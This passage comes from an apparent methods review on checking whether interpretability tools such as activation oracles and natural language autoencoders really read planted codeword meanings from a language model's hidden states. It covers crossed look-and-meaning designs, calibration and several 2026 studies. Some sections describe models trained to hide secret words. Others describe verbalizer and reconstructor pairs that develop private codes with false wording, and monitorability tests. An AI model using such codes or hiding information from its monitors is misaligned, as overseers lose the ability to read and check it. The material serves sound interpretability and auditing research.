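The sound-symbolism and pseudoword results don't really conflict, although both studies tested GPT-4o. Jeong and colleagues asked for a broad impression of words expected to give a strong one, and compared the answers with average human ratings. The Italian tests involved a more specific relation in meaning and compared the answers with individual choices. A model could associate "kiki" with sharpness without having any basis for judging whether "enfi" resembles alcoholism.

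Neither study shows how often a model will guess when asked to explain a string. Low agreement with people doesn't rule out guessing, since a model may guess from the string's tokens in ways that no person would. Testers therefore shouldn't rely on their own sense of what a string seems to mean. Strings such as "zarnikol" may give stronger cues than the words in these experiments, because their endings resemble those of a class of real words. Personal names do give stronger cues, since verbalizers guessed people's countries from them.

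### Crossing look and meaning

The most informative test assigns meanings to strings at random, so that look and meaning agree for some strings and conflict for others. Before planting anything, the tester asks the untrained model about each candidate string several times and keeps the strings that get a consistent answer. Suppose the model takes "zarnikol" for a medicine and "brontavia" for a country. The possible pairs are then:

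| String | Agreeing meaning | Conflicting meaning |
|---|---|---|
| zarnikol | Mention a medicine | Mention a country |
| brontavia | Mention a country | Mention a medicine |

With more strings, the experimenter randomly chooses which ones get a meaning that fits their appearance and which get a meaning that fits another string. Each meaning should appear in both groups, because otherwise one group might have easier meanings. Each model should also be trained on both kinds of pair, so that a difference between models isn't mistaken for an effect of the strings' appearance.

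Suppose a method explains 30 of 50 agreeing pairs correctly (0.60) and 5 of 50 conflicting pairs (0.10). In a simple model of how this could happen, the method truly reads the meaning with probability r. Otherwise it guesses from the look of the string, and the guess is right with probability g if look and meaning agree, and never if they conflict. The expected scores are

agreeing = r + (1 − r)g

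conflicting = r.

The score on conflicting pairs gives r = 0.10 directly. Then

g = (0.60 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.56.

Of the 30 correct explanations for agreeing pairs, about 5 were readings and 25 were guesses. A tester who had used only agreeing pairs would have reported a success rate of 60%. The estimate of r is rough, because 5 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 21%.

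The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The method reads both kinds of pair equally often.** A model may learn "mention a medicine" more easily for a word that already looks like a drug. Part of the gap would then come from better planting, so the tester should compare how strongly the two groups of codewords affect behaviour.
- **Guesses never succeed on conflicting pairs.** With a short list of possible meanings, some will. If a guess is right 5% of the time on conflicting pairs, r falls to (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.05, half the original estimate.
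- **Each answer is either a reading or a guess.** A verbalizer may combine both sources, and a strong cue from the spelling may override a weak signal in the hidden state. In that case, r measures how often a reading prevails over a misleading appearance, which understates how much the method can extract from a string without one.
- **The tester has sorted the pairs correctly.** If the method associates "zarnikol" with a chemical company instead of a medicine, some pairs that count as agreeing don't agree for that method. Where the verbalizer is a different model, the tester should also find out what that model guesses.

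The wrong answers can test the model. If guessing works the same way in both groups, (1 − r)g = 50% of the answers for conflicting pairs should name the meaning the string appears to have. If only 20% do, something other than guessing probably raised the score on agreeing pairs.

In PersonaQA, the trained verbalizer scored 0.72 on countries with fitting facts and 0.03 with shuffled ones. The same arithmetic gives r = 0.03 and g = 0.71, which predicts that about 69% of its answers for shuffled people would name the country that suits the name. The actual figure was 94%, so at least one assumption fails here, but the higher figure is even stronger evidence of guessing.

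### Cheaper checks

A crossed design needs dozens of planted pairs. Other checks need only one or two extra plants, or none, but each can miss something.

| Check | Sign of a guess | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained control | The explanation was the same before planting | A guess that training changed without conveying the meaning |
| Same meaning, new spelling | The explanation changes with the spelling | A vague or default answer that suits any string |
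| Same spelling, new meaning | The explanation stays the same | An answer that reflects the training in general and not this string |
| Repeated sampling | The explanations vary widely | A guess that comes out the same every time |
| Agreement across positions | The explanation appears at only one position | A guess from the spelling, which later hidden states may also represent |

The untrained control can also raise a false alarm. If the planted meaning of "zarnikol" is "mention a medicine", even a perfect reading will match the untrained model's guess, because the word sounds like a drug name. This codeword can't distinguish a real reading from a guess, so the tester needs one whose planted meaning conflicts with its look.

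To test whether a method guesses from spelling, researchers could plant the same meaning, "reply in one sentence", on both "zarnikol" and "brontavia". If the method explains them as "a medicine" and "a country", it has guessed from the spelling. If it explains both as "a style of response", it passes this test but hasn't identified the specific instruction.

Keeping the spelling and changing the meaning is more informative, because both the spelling guess and the vague answer then stay the same. Researchers train one copy of the model to reply to "zarnikol" in one sentence and another to reply in rhyme. A different explanation for each copy can't come from the spelling alone. It could still come from a general trace of the training, since a verbalizer might detect that a model has practised rhyming, whatever string it is reading. Asking both copies about an invented word that was absent from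 the training would reveal this. (For a new token, which has no spelling, the equivalent check is to start training from a different word.)

Repeated sampling and agreement across positions require the fewest resources because they need no further training. They are also the easiest to misread, because they measure a method's consistency, and guesses can be consistent too.

### True themes and false details

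Much of the evidence on agreement across positions comes from natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic as a way to describe hidden states without asking a question. An autoencoder of this kind consists of two modified copies of the studied model. A verbalizer V turns a hidden state h into a short text z, and a reconstructor R turns the text back into a vector. Training minimises the average of

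‖h − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns from its errors in the ordinary way. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for texts from which the reconstructor rebuilds the state more accurately. The usual score is

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always answering with the average state),

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

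This objective doesn't require the verbalizer's text to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on summaries of the text that led to each state, then penalised it for moving too far from that style. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers began writing garbled text while their scores rose.

The descriptions often have the right theme but the wrong details. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and even the false claims were usually related to the subject. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, although reconstruction improved.

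Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the verbalizer on the last ten positions of each text. Claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true, so the researchers read the descriptions for themes and trust a specific claim more if it recurs.

Both habits are less reliable with an opaque string, whose spelling can suggest a false theme. If the hidden state at "zarnikol" suggests a medicine, the states at the following words may inherit that cue, causing the claim to recur. The evidence for trusting recurring claims also comes from claims that the researchers could check against the text, whereas a planted meaning isn't in the text.

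A true meaning may also fail to recur across positions or layers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on models trained to hide a secret word. The descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else, and averaging the hidden states over more positions steadily reduced the success rate. For six of the secret words, the verbalizer did better with states from an early layer than with states from layer 24, which it had learned to describe. Discarding every claim that appears at only one position or layer could therefore remove the right answer.

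Unlike an activation oracle, an autoencoder has the advantage of receiving no question on which to base a guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles. When they asked one about a model's reply on electronic locks, the oracle gave a made-up explanation about making a brand name memorable. Rewording a question could also change an oracle's test score by 10 percentage points.

But even without a question, the verbalizer still has its own knowledge. In another experiment, the studied model had been trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The autoencoder sometimes named that study, although its training text included none of these documents. This helped an auditing agent find the cause of the model's behaviour. However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same trained model, so the name could have come from its own knowledge.

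### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a claim true

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction score shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the state, not that the description is true. A false description can still rebuild the right state, just as "the house where the dentist lives" can direct a visitor to the right house even if its owner is a vet, as long as the visitor also thinks the owner is a dentist.

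Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this claim by claim on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The test changes one specific claim in a description to a false alternative and measures

drop = score of the original description − score of the changed description.

The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Dingeto changed the 1,517 specific claims in them, only about 2% of the claims lowered the score by more than 0.05. Paraphrasing a description lowered the score only slightly, but hiding its content words lowered it drastically. The autoencoder evidently rebuilt the state from the text's general subject.

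The 2% is a lower bound because the method is insensitive. In a related control, when a topic was known to be in the state, the method detected it only 28% of the time. The other 98% of the claims were not necessarily false, since a claim can be true and still make no difference to the reconstruction. A good score is no evidence for such a claim.

Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories, where the true content of every hidden state was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. As a hypothetical example, the verbalizer might always write "lantern" when the story contains a mirror, and the reconstructor might learn to turn "lantern" back into the state for a mirror. Using a separately trained reconstructor exposed these codes. With the original reconstructor, 53% to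 89% of the coded claims affected the reconstruction, but only 8% to 23% did with the separately trained one. True claims still affected the reconstruction with both.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compared true descriptions with plausible rivals, using a released autoencoder's reconstructor as a stand-in for a human checker. Unlike a human, the reconstructor could compare descriptions against the real hidden state. It picked the true description over a description of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the rival differed from the true description by a single false claim, it picked correctly 60.2% of the time. With 35 such comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

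The "true" descriptions in this test were the autoencoder's own, so they may have contained errors, which would make the comparison less clear. Private codes don't seem to explain the result, because having another model reword the descriptions barely affected the reconstruction. Dingeto's paraphrase test on a released autoencoder supports the same conclusion. The codes found so far come from small artificial systems, whereas insensitivity to details appears in autoencoders people actually use.

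A high reconstruction score for "reply in one sentence" as a codeword's meaning wouldn't rule out "reply in one paragraph". The tester can score both descriptions, but if the scores are nearly equal, the tester can decide between them only by observing the model's behaviour.

Training the verbalizer to make true claims helps somewhat. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewarded claims supported by the text and penalised false ones. A short final phase of training with the judge made the descriptions considerably more accurate. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is another way to avoid false claims. They also found that longer training could improve reconstruction while making the descriptions less useful, for example by revealing less about which historical period a text came from, so the version with the best reconstruction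 score is not necessarily the most trustworthy.

Dingeto proposes training the studied model itself so that a simple classifier can read chosen facts from its hidden states and check the verbalizer's claims about them. The method worked well in the artificial stories and partly in a small pretrained model. It does not help with a string in a finished model, where nobody knew in advance which meaning to keep readable.

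### How far to trust a confident answer

Testers could use a confidence score to set aside doubtful explanations, if the score reflects how often the explanations are right. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five such scores on four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The oracles had to read the hidden states of models that each hid one of 20 secret words, and name the word. The researchers collected 6,000 answers for each combination of score and oracle.

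A score is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N the total. An oracle that always claims 100% confidence and is right 41% of the time has a calibration error of 0.59. The AUC measures something different, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one. The table shows the lowest and highest values over the four oracles.

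| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the answer word | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice among the 20 words | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The numerical confidence scores that the oracles wrote were useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. The researchers got a useful signal when they instead made the oracle choose among five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and looked at the probability of each label. The most probable label was still "very high" for almost every answer, so the signal came from how much probability the other labels received.

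Forced choice also improved accuracy, from 22–43% in free text to 53–65%. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates. Instead, the oracles wrote words such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the question or the prompt. In a third to a half of these cases, the same oracle picked the right word from the list. An oracle may therefore have extracted something even when its free-text answer is wrong.

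Someone with an unknown string has no such list, so agreement among samples is the safest choice. Its calibration depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to set the temperature well. Codewords could serve the same purpose for opaque strings, but success rates differed by as much as tenfold between secret words, so the result may not hold for a new string.

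The choice of codewords for this adjustment matters even more. In the secret-word test, wrong answers were mostly generic and tended to get lower confidence than right ones, but a misleading spelling could produce the same wrong answer in all 20 samples. If a tester calibrates the method from the earlier example on its 50 agreeing pairs, the method will assign an average confidence of about 60%, but it is right only 10% of the time on conflicting pairs. The calibration set should therefore include conflicting pairs, and the tester should report the calibration error for them separately.

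### Confident blindness to a trained concept

An oracle can also be confidently wrong because of its own training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested whether an oracle reads a model better after training on that model's hidden states. The experiment used copies of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". The researchers trained some oracles on the original model, some on a copy with the same secret word as the model under test, and some on a copy with a different word.

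For copies that were trained only on the guessing game and that gave hints, the oracles trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same word only 35%. Giving credit for close associations raised the last figure to 51%, compared with 99% for the oracles trained on the original model. For copies that had learned to refuse questions about the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

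The blindness was specific to the word. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on the "moon" copy did the reverse. A simple classifier could still identify the missing word from the oracle's hidden states. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 made the word more probable again, so the training had mainly changed how the oracle turned that information into an answer. The paper doesn't establish why this happens, but training may lead the oracle to ignore a concept present in every example because it doesn't help to tell the examples apart.

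These oracles often gave the wrong word with high confidence, so a confidence threshold wouldn't reliably catch the error. For a codeword experiment, training the oracle on the original model is safer and also keeps the planted meaning out of the oracle's own weights. If only the trained model is available, the tester can plant the same meaning on another string in a second model and check whether the oracle reports it there. If the oracle fails on both strings but another method can find the meaning in the hidden states, that suggests the oracle can't report that meaning.
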